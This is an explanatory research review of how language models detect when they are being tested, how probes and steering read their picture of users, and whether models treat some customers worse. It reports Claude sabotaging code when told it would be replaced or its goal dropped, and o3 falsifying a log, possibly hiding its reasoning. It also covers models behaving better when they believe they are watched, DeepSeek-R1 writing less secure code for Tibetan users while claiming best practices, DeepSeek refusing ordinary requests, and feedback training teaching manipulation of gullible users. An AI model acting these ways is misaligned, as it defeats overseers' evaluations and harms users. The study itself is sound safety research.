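The usual method is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from deployment. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from early 2025, describes a small version of this. Its three authors rated 198 prompts and transcripts for realism, then asked several models about them using 162 differently worded questions. The answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated fairly well with the authors' ratings, at about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent sessions (1 would be perfect agreement), though the authors often disagreed with each other.

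The researchers also looked for the features that made a transcript seem real to the models. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typos suggested a real person. In agent sessions, generic file names such as "foo/bar.py" suggested a test, and a user who changed the requirements halfway through suggested real work. Holroyd's session would probably look real because its folders were named after substations and it included a hurried request to fix something before the night shift.

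The project grew into *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025). Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) credit it in *EvalDetectBench* as the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and tested nine leading models. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

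### Twelve models and 746 transcripts

Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from deployment. The tests cover software bugs, science questions and attempts to get harmful answers. The deployment transcripts include coding sessions that users published and chats that people shared through public links. About a third of the transcripts show agents at work, and the rest are chats.

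Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. If four of five answers about a physics question pointed to a test, compared with one of five about Holroyd's session, the model would have ranked that pair correctly. A model's AUROC is the share of pairs it ranked correctly, out of more than 137,000 pairs of one test transcript and one real-use transcript, with ties counting as half.

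| Model | Released | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.87 |
| Four open models | December 2025 to March 2026 | 0.78–0.81 |

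All 12 models did much better than guessing, and the newer OpenAI and Google models beat the older ones. The newer Claude models also beat the older ones, but Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line, so size may explain that gap as well as age does.

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.89 can still make many mistakes. It might, for example, miss a third of the tests and mistake one in ten real sessions for tests.

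The scores also depend heavily on the choice of transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.95 on the agent tasks in the 2025 benchmark but only 0.76 overall on this one. Many of the chat tests are short exam-style questions, which are easy to spot, but the deployment set includes 20 conversations from an Anthropic exercise in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. A model that labelled those conversations as tests would be marked wrong, even though the label would be reasonable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their public collection is unlikely to match the real traffic of any AI company.

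### The wording of the question

Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them with every model. Li and colleagues wrote or borrowed 20 questions and used a fifth of the transcripts to search for the best combination for each model. Among the six leading models they examined most closely, this raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 for three and left it unchanged for the other three.

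No question was among the best for all six models. A question about who stood to benefit from the exchange worked for five, but GPT-5.4 did no better than chance on it.

GPT-5.4 could also give opposite answers about the same transcripts, depending on the question. Two of the benchmarks consist of real software bugs and realistic office tasks. When the researchers asked whether the motive in these transcripts was to get something done or to measure the model, GPT-5.4 almost always chose getting something done, but it usually chose a test when they asked where the transcripts had come from. Both answers are reasonable because someone can test a model by giving it a practical task.

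Models also interpreted the same clue differently. The instructions for one office task, which was to make a spreadsheet of profits and losses, included the line "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as proof of a test, but GPT-5.4 pointed out that real work gets reviewed too.

The wording of the question can also affect how often a model mistakes real use for a test. In a comment on the 2025 interim report, someone with access to Anthropic's internal Claude Code traffic described asking Claude Sonnet 4 whether each of 100 randomly chosen prompts from that traffic was real or a test. With one wording, the model called 94 of them real on all three tries, and the other six looked as if they might be tests. With another wording, it mistook far more real prompts for tests. The check was informal, but it used prompts from inside an AI developer,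 which public collections rarely include.

A poor score may therefore mean only that the researchers asked the wrong question. The question itself can also make the model suspect a test. If it raises suspicion equally for every transcript, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but it may raise suspicion more for some transcripts than others, which could change both. All these studies also assume that models answer honestly, and Li and colleagues point out that neither they nor earlier researchers had tested this.

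### Some models' writing looks more real

Li and colleagues then checked whether it mattered which model had written a transcript. They took coding sessions run on six models and had each model judge about 50 sessions from each of the six. All the sessions came from real use, so the writer should have made no difference.

On average, 41% of the judges' verdicts on Claude Opus 4.5's sessions were "test", compared with 53% for the GPT models' sessions and 60% for the Gemini models'. All six judges found the Opus sessions the most realistic, so the GPT and Gemini judges were not simply favoring their own company's style.

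The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in the scores. The judge's identity explained 27%, because some models call things tests more readily than others. Most of the rest came from differences the analysis did not separate, such as the content of each session.

People might use different models for different jobs, so the researchers also cut each session down to the user's opening message and the model's first reply. The Opus 4.5 sessions still looked the most real. But when the judging model replaced each first reply with its own, the tasks from Opus 4.5's users looked the most like tests, so something about Opus 4.5's writing had made its sessions look real.

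Some apparent evaluation awareness could therefore be a reaction to style. When GPT-5.4 takes the benchmark, it judges fresh agent tests that it completed itself, alongside real sessions by various models, including Claude. If it treats Claude's style as a sign of real use, its score goes up even if it detects nothing about the test. The same tendency could lower a Claude model's score, because its own test transcripts would look real. Desai and colleagues found that leading models recognize nearly all of Claude's texts, which makes this kind of effect plausible, although a judge could react to a style without identifying whose it is.

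OpenAI researchers proposed making tests more realistic by having the model under test rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages this way, the original writer's identity still accounted for 8–11% of the variation.

They recommend comparing tests with real sessions from the same model family. When there are too few of those sessions, they slightly adjust the scores of the other real sessions to bring them closer to the scores the judge gives sessions from its own family. This raised the AUROC by another 0.03–0.07, but the gain is hard to interpret. Each transcript has at most six possible scores, and the adjustment is usually too small to reverse the order of two transcripts with different scores, so it probably works mainly by breaking ties. The scores in the table above do not include this adjustment.

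### When the task gives the test away

A test can look suspicious because of its task or because its surroundings seem fake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to separate these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with real Claude Code sessions by the institute's staff. They had a model summarize the task in each session, then ran the same tasks in a simulation where another model played the user and made up the results of every command. They also used the simulation for sabotage scenarios, in which the model being tested worked as a research assistant inside Anthropic and had chances to undermine safety research.

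The researchers showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to be a test. When the tasks came from real work, the models could barely tell simulated sessions from real ones. The most accurate, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 that the institute calls Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time, and most of the others did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated sessions each model judged were its own, but this difference in authorship didn't help most of the models.

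The same models had little trouble recognizing the sabotage scenarios as tests. In their explanations, they often mentioned that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high, so they might also mistake a real, sensitive deployment for a test.

The high scores on public benchmarks therefore depend as much on the benchmarks as on the models' ability to detect tests. Models can easily recognize exam questions and placeholder file names, but a careful tester can avoid them. It is much harder to disguise a task that almost nobody gives a model in ordinary work.

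### Mentioning a test unprompted

A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Souly and colleagues therefore also counted how often models raised the possibility unprompted, either in their answers or in the reasoning that some models write out before answering.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
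| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

These figures count any mention of a possible test, however tentative. The models often raised the idea and then carried on as if the situation were real. The model running the simulation could also rewind a conversation and try again if the tested model became suspicious. The figures average over both abandoned and final attempts.

Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5, but it was slightly better at recognizing the sabotage scenarios as tests when asked directly. A model that mentions tests less often may therefore be just as good at recognizing them, or better. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so they could infer little about whether it had recognized one.

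*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's research blog, examined versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a stage of training meant to improve its general abilities. The stage included no alignment tests, which check for bad behavior such as deception. Even so, o3 mentioned being in an alignment test in 2% of its attempts at such tests at the start of the stage and in 20.6% by the end. On tests of engineering ability, none of the versions mentioned being in an alignment test.

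Later training made some of this reasoning disappear. In one test, o3 had an incentive to falsify a log. Before this training, it reasoned about grading or monitoring in 54.9% of attempts and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, these figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. The researchers were still working on a way to tell which.

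Such reasoning is very rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies in public traffic. Models seem to bring this up far more often in tests than in real use, even when nobody asks. But alignment tests often mention rules, penalties or review boards, which would make anyone think about monitoring, so the difference may be only partly due to models recognizing the tests.

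### The models of late 2026

Li and colleagues' comparison includes no models released after March 2026. For newer models, the main evidence comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on the model's behavior. Its card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June, describes significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always put into words.

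*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, gives even higher figures for that model. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

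The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests can establish. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Counting the model's remarks about tests may therefore become a less reliable way to measure evaluation awareness.

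The percentages for Mythos 5.2 and Astra measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the two models. They also come only from tests. A model that suspected a test in 43% of tests and 43% of real conversations would get the same 43% figure, even though it couldn't tell tests from real use. An AUROC requires transcripts of both, and neither model seems to have a published AUROC.

Some early evidence suggests that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. Because the extra line told the models they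 were being tested, the experiment doesn't measure whether they could have recognized the test by themselves.

### A bank or a ministry?

None of this shows that a model can tell a bank from a ministry. In either place, a placeholder file name can reveal a test, and a user who keeps changing the requirements suggests real use. If a model classifies Holroyd's session as real, it still needs other clues to infer that she works for an electricity network. Opus 4.6's AUROC of 0.89 therefore doesn't measure how well it would recognize her employer.

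Models can also recognize a test but be wrong about who is running it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya quote METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, as observing that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred it was being tested but named the wrong organization, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in the five alignment tests they studied. However, o3 may not have been referring to the group, since it seemed to use the word for almost anything related to AI safety or testing. In the real conversations where models had reasoned about grading or monitoring, they found no awareness of the deployment environment.

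The institute's simulation is an example of the opposite mistake. Its prompts falsely told Opus 4.5 Preview that it was an internal assistant at Anthropic. The model was sometimes unsure, especially when the task involved safety research, but it rarely challenged the claim.

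## What happens inside a model when it forms a picture of its user and setting?

The evidence so far comes from what models write. A model that doesn't object to a false claim in its prompt that it works inside Anthropic may have accepted the claim or detected the simulation without mentioning it. To look for the difference, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it reads and writes. Each layer of the model updates these lists, and the last layer turns them into a probability for every possible next token.

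### Why predicting text rewards guessing the writer

In the first and longest stage of training, each prediction of the next token carries a penalty, measured here in bits:

penalty = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Suppose the next word is either "colour" or "color", and writers use both equally often. A model with no information about the writer can only give each spelling a probability of 50%, for a penalty of 1 bit. Now suppose "lorry" appeared earlier, and 95% of people who write "lorry" also write "colour". A model that gives "colour" a probability of 95% has an average penalty of 0.29 bits. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower the penalty, which strengthens whatever calculation leads from "lorry" to "colour".

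A model could learn a separate link for every pair of British words, but a single internal signal for "British writer" would help it predict "tyre", "autumn" and dates with the day first. Knowing the setting helps in the same way, because a control-room log continues differently from a recipe. Training scores only the predicted text, so the model never has to state its guess about the writer or setting.

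The same calculations run when the model is an assistant. The phrase "Since the clocks went back" might shift the activations toward a representation of Britain, and the model might then check how Holroyd's script handles London time without writing that she seems to be British.

Later training can reward such guesses by accident. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, traced this to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. To predict those answers, the model had to guess the writer's first language from small traces in the English. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian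 when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the term "user model" for the inferences a model makes about its user. To study one such inference, the researchers gave a model a message from someone who lifts heavy weights at the gym, then made it fill in the person's gender in a Wikipedia-style infobox. The model doesn't fill in an infobox in ordinary conversation, so researchers need another way to read its guess there.

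### Reading an attribute with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to read out one property. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of a particular age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They gave each conversation to Llama 2 Chat 13B, followed by a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at the sentence's last token.

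The probe multiplies each activation (x) by a weight (w), adds up the results, and turns the total (s) into a probability:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the probe gives high probabilities to the right labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the conversations and tested on the rest. Accuracy in the best layer was 94–98%, depending on the attribute.

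The added sentence might have prompted a guess that the model would not otherwise have made. A second set of probes, which used the end of the user's own message instead, was still 91–96% accurate.

The researchers then put the readings on a dashboard beside the chat, and 19 people used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age group, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 had a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. Guessing that every participant was a college-educated woman aged 18 to 64 would have been right at least 82% of the time.

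### Is the probe reading the user or the words?

A model's activations must carry information about the user's words for the model to respond to them. A probe can therefore find anything those words reveal about the user, even if the model never infers it. Viegas (2024), one of Chen's co-authors, illustrated the problem in a talk with the sentence "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe labels the writer as wealthy, but it may have detected only that the word "Rolls-Royce" is associated with wealth.

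Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this with a classifier that used only counts of short text sequences from the same conversations, not activations. It scored 92–98%, about the same as the probes. The models that wrote the conversations were instructed to make the user's attribute show, so the text contained many cues.

Garg proposes judging a probe by how much it adds to what the text alone gives away:

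share of possible improvement = (probe accuracy − text-only accuracy) ÷ (1 − text-only accuracy)

Some probes do well by this measure. A probe trained on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a text-only classifier managed 49%. The probe therefore achieved 94% of the possible improvement. For Chen and colleagues' user attributes, the text-only score was already so high that a probe could improve on it only slightly. Garg concludes that the accuracies of Chen and colleagues' probes neither establish nor rule out a user model.

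Even a real inference may have no effect on the answer. A probe could probably detect whether Holroyd's message begins with "The", but the opening word would not change how the model repairs her script.

### Changing the activations

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers can change its activations and watch the output, which they call steering. They add a direction v, such as a probe's weights, with a chosen strength N:

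new x = x + N × v

If the answer changes while the prompt stays the same, the change in activations must have caused it.

For each attribute, Chen and colleagues asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style hair for a formal event. They steered the model toward each of two opposite groups and had GPT-4 match the two answers to the groups. Guessing would be right half the time.

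| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy: probe on the added sentence | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy: probe on the user's message | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success: probe on the added sentence | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success: probe on the user's message | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The probes on the user's message were slightly worse for identifying attributes but better for steering the model's answers, so the direction that best reveals an attribute is not necessarily the one that most affects the answer.

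The effects could be hard for a user to notice. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its picture of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Steering can also correct a model's mistake about its user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández reduced the effect of stereotypes by pushing the model's activations toward the identity the user had stated.

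A strong push along a direction can also disrupt a model, or bring up a topic such as saving money, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent its user. A convincing test therefore needs comparisons with equally strong pushes along random directions.

### Using the model's own guesses as labels

Chen and colleagues trained their probes to predict who the user was supposed to be. But a probe meant to find the model's picture of the user should predict what the model infers about the user, even when the model is wrong. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, got labels for this kind of probe by asking three small open models multiple-choice questions about the users in about 58,000 conversations and prompts. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, income and whether the user meant harm.

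They then used two copies of each model. The first copy processed the conversation, and a filter compressed its activations to 128 numbers. The second copy received only the questions, and another filter added those 128 numbers to its activations. The researchers trained the filters until the second copy's answers resembled the first's. The 128 numbers must therefore contain much of what the model uses to answer questions about its user.

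Steering with these numbers flipped Llama 3.1 8B's answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering with the full activations and 13% for a random direction. The steering was not very selective, since it also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time. Changing the user's apparent intent changed how often the model refused harmful requests, while changing the apparent gender had little more effect than steering in a random direction. So, at least in this model, the picture of the user affects more than answers to questions about the user.

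Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on short tasks that opened with an explicit cue about the user. These probes scored an F1 of 0.98 or more on similar prompts, but only 0.39–0.43 when predicting the model's guesses in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70–0.72. A high score on prompts with explicit cues is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe would predict a model's guess about Holroyd.

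Most of the information in the 128 numbers was the same for every user. The probes classified the average as a European man with a middle income and good intentions, but with high confidence only for the intentions. None of these studies probed for the user's employer, so they don't show whether a model forms an internal picture of the organization where it is deployed.

### A test or real use?

Researchers have probed one aspect of the setting, which is whether the model is in a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built their probe for Llama 3.3 70B from the difference between two averages:

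v = average activations in test examples − average activations in deployment examples

The researchers built their preferred probe from simple pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair asked the model a question, such as whether it was aware of being in an evaluation, but one gave the answer "yes" and the other "no". To score a new prompt, the researchers multiplied each token's activations by the matching numbers in v, added up the products, and averaged the totals over all tokens.

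The probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.82. A random direction scored 0.52, prompt length 0.58, the number of special characters 0.60, and a probe that had learned only to tell "yes" from "no" 0.68. So the probe detected more than length or punctuation. But the researchers chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts, which tends to inflate a score, and they did not compare the probe with a text-only classifier like Garg's.

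The researchers also tried the probe on four sets of prompts from tests of deception. It classified 100% of the prompts in the first set as test-like, 94% in the second, 81% in the third and 37% in the fourth. The researchers suggest the fourth set may have scored lower because its prompts were more concise and closer to real situations. The probe also classified some real users' math questions as test-like.

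It is less clear whether larger models represent the difference more strongly. In 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used the same method on 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal grew predictably with size. But they left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because those models may have seen test questions in training. They also measured the signal by how far the AUROC was from 0.5, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which usually ranked cases the wrong way round, counted as much as one with 0.7.

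In 2026 results for 11 Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models, the signal sometimes weakened as models in the same family got larger, so the results don't support a general rule about size. In the Qwen and Gemma families, a probe worked best at a late layer in the smaller models and at an early layer in the larger ones.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe finds only the property that someone has trained it to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more open-ended method, which uses two extra copies of a model. The first receives the activations for one token and writes a short explanation of them. The second receives only the explanation and tries to recreate the activations. Training reduces the error between the original activations, h, and the recreated ones, ĥ:

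error = ‖h − ĥ‖², the sum of the squared differences

This error should be small only if the explanation captures much of what the activations contain. The method gave researchers their first hint about the faulty training examples, because the explanations mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka".

Anthropic also used it to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized that it was being tested. The explanations showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions, such as deleting important files. They appeared in under 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

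These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if even one explanation mentioned a test. If the tokens were independent, a 0.6% chance of a mention at each token would flag 26% of transcripts. The researchers warn that the measure is useful only for comparisons, so 26% is not the model's estimate of the chance that it is in a test.

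SWE-bench is also all programming, while people use claude.ai for many things. Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions are a closer match to SWE-bench, and the method flagged two of 50 (4%), both about designing tests. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Some explanations mentioned SWE-bench by name, so the model may have recognized famous problems rather than anything about its situation.

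Further checks mostly supported the method. When the researchers rewrote prompts from 11 tests to look more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every test. Steering the model toward or away from the idea of being tested moved the share in the expected direction in all six tests. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about being tested more often than the explanations detected it.

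The explanations can also be wrong. They sometimes quote phrases that aren't in the text, and their general themes are more reliable than their details. A small error in recreating the activations doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. The first copy starts by learning to imitate summaries that Claude wrote. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced those summaries with implausible statements in a version for a small Qwen model. That version recreated the activations nearly as well, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

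### Reading activations or asking the model

Asking a model what it has inferred is easy and works with any model. Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which for Claude or GPT usually only the developer has.

But as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains, researchers can't tell from conversation alone whether a model is reporting a real internal state or giving a plausible story. Asking the question can also lead the model to infer something it hadn't before. If someone asks Holroyd's coding agent where she works, it can combine the folder names with the night shifts, which it may never have done while fixing the bug. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to read activations from the original response instead. The model might also answer dishonestly, as with the questions about tests.

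Reading activations doesn't completely avoid these problems. Holmov and colleagues got their labels by asking the model, and Nguyen and colleagues built their preferred probe from questions about being tested. Failing to find a representation is also weak evidence that none exists, because researchers may have looked at the wrong layer or tokens.

Internal evidence is most useful for finding information that a model represents but that doesn't appear in its output. It can't show by itself how that information will affect the model's behavior.

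## Does the apparent user or setting already change what models do?

In experiments, researchers can fairly easily change what a model does by changing its apparent user or setting. Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut far less often when told it was being tested, and Chen and colleagues changed a chatbot's flight advice by altering its representation of the user.

Neither of those results involved a real customer. There is now some evidence that models treat some customers worse, in some cases because of an accident of training and in others because somebody set them up that way.

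### Less secure code for Tibet

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported what looks like an accidental difference in the behavior of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added details such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, which produced 30,250 responses. Another language model then rated the security of the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

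DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

In one example, the researchers asked for code to handle PayPal transactions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a secure version. When they added that the code was for a financial institution in Tibet, the model put secret values directly into the code, read the user's data in an unsafe way, and wrote a program that wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use. It still told the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

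The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always agreed. It sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. The researchers ran the model themselves, without the filters on DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must have come from its training.

All of this tests conduct rather than recognition, because the system prompt stated the customer and place outright.

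CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" and "Falun Gong" with something bad, which could then have affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. It says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

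If this explanation is right, nobody intended DeepSeek-R1's code to be worse, so its behavior is not targeted sabotage, but it would still harm a Tibetan customer as much as deliberate sabotage would.

### Could the Tibet result be chance?

CrowdStrike reports that several of the added details made a statistically significant difference, but it doesn't give the p-values (the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if the added details had no effect). The published figures are enough for a rough check. Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 programs per system prompt, and CrowdStrike's description of its method implies the same number for the baseline.

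| System prompt | Programs | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details added | 250 | About 48 | 19% |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 250 | 68 | 27.2% |

A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03 for this difference, which would usually count as significant for a single comparison. But the 121 system prompts allow 120 comparisons with the baseline. Even if none of the added details had any effect, about six of these comparisons would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and in about three of those the code would look worse than the baseline.

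The simplest correction divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons:

0.05 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.0004

The Tibet result falls far short of that. Although the correction is strict, the 27.2% figure isn't convincing by itself. A better analysis would compare the rates task by task, which could strengthen or weaken the evidence.

The overall pattern is more persuasive. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which are among the subjects a Chinese developer would be most likely to treat as sensitive. If the bad results were due to chance, they would be more likely to also involve retailers, drug companies and environmental groups. The researchers could test this properly by combining all the system prompts that mention Tibet and comparing them with otherwise identical ones that don't.

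That comparison would also help because the system prompt behind the 27.2% figure mentioned both Tibet and an industrial control system, while the baseline mentioned neither. Some of the increase could have come from the control system. CrowdStrike doesn't publish the rate for a control system with no location, which would be the most relevant result for a company like Wexmoor Grid.

The automated judge could also have affected the results. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a person had also rated. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, but the judge itself might have been biased if the code it rated included words like "Tibet".

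In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete web app for a Uyghur community, using a prompt with several sensitive terms. DeepSeek-R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws each time. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder. This difference is more striking than eight percentage points, but CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of attempts or comparable counts of flaws for the two sites.

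The results are good enough to justify testing other models for the same problem. They don't give a reliable estimate of how large the problem is, and DeepSeek-R1 is now nearly two years old.

### A hundred companies in copyright headers

A smaller experiment in 2025 found no similar difference in Claude Sonnet 4. It tested whether the model would write worse code for companies it disliked.

The researcher first used two extreme scenarios to check whether Claude would sabotage code at all. In one, the system prompt told Claude that its main goal was serving American interests, and an email then announced that the company was abandoning its "America-first" approach. In the other, an email warned that a new AI would replace Claude once it finished the function it was writing. Claude often sabotaged the function, for example by adding pointless delays, and in some code comments it described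 the work as intentionally inefficient.

The researcher then tried a task closer to ordinary work. To measure Claude's preferences, he had it choose between pairs of large American companies 50,000 times and used the choices to rank 100 companies. Coca-Cola and Costco ranked near the top, while oil and gas companies tended to rank near the bottom. Claude then wrote the same eight functions for each company, with only a copyright line at the top of the file to indicate the customer.

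The ranking had almost no relationship with the quality of the code. Claude's preference had a correlation of 0.03 with the share of tests passed, −0.01 with running time and 0.02 with memory use, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship.

This is some evidence against a general tendency to do worse work for disliked companies. But the experiment would have missed many other kinds of unequal treatment:

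- **The clue was weak.** Claude may have ignored the copyright line.
- **The preferences may not have been real.** When asked which company it preferred, Claude may have picked the better investment or simply the more familiar name.
- **The functions were easy.** Claude passed most of the tests even when it was sabotaging the code, so the pass rate was a poor measure of sabotage.
- **The tests didn't check security.** The code could have passed every test and still contained the kinds of flaws that CrowdStrike looked for.

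A correlation is also a poor way to find sabotage aimed at a single company. Suppose Claude had failed every test for its least favorite company and passed every test for the other 99. The failures would have been obvious in the individual scores, but if the companies were evenly spaced in the ranking, the correlation would have been only about 0.17, which isn't statistically significant with 100 companies.

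A saboteur's target might also be unrelated to which companies the model favors. The test of Claude doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's results, because it used a different model, a subtler clue and a different measure of quality.

### When training rewards singling people out

A model can also learn to treat a few users differently because this earns it better feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

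The model was trained in rounds. In each round, it answered simulated users, another language model judged whether each user would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training made the well-received kinds of answers more likely. In one set of conversations, the model acted as a therapist for people who were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to go ahead. The prompt included background on each user, which suggested that this minority was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

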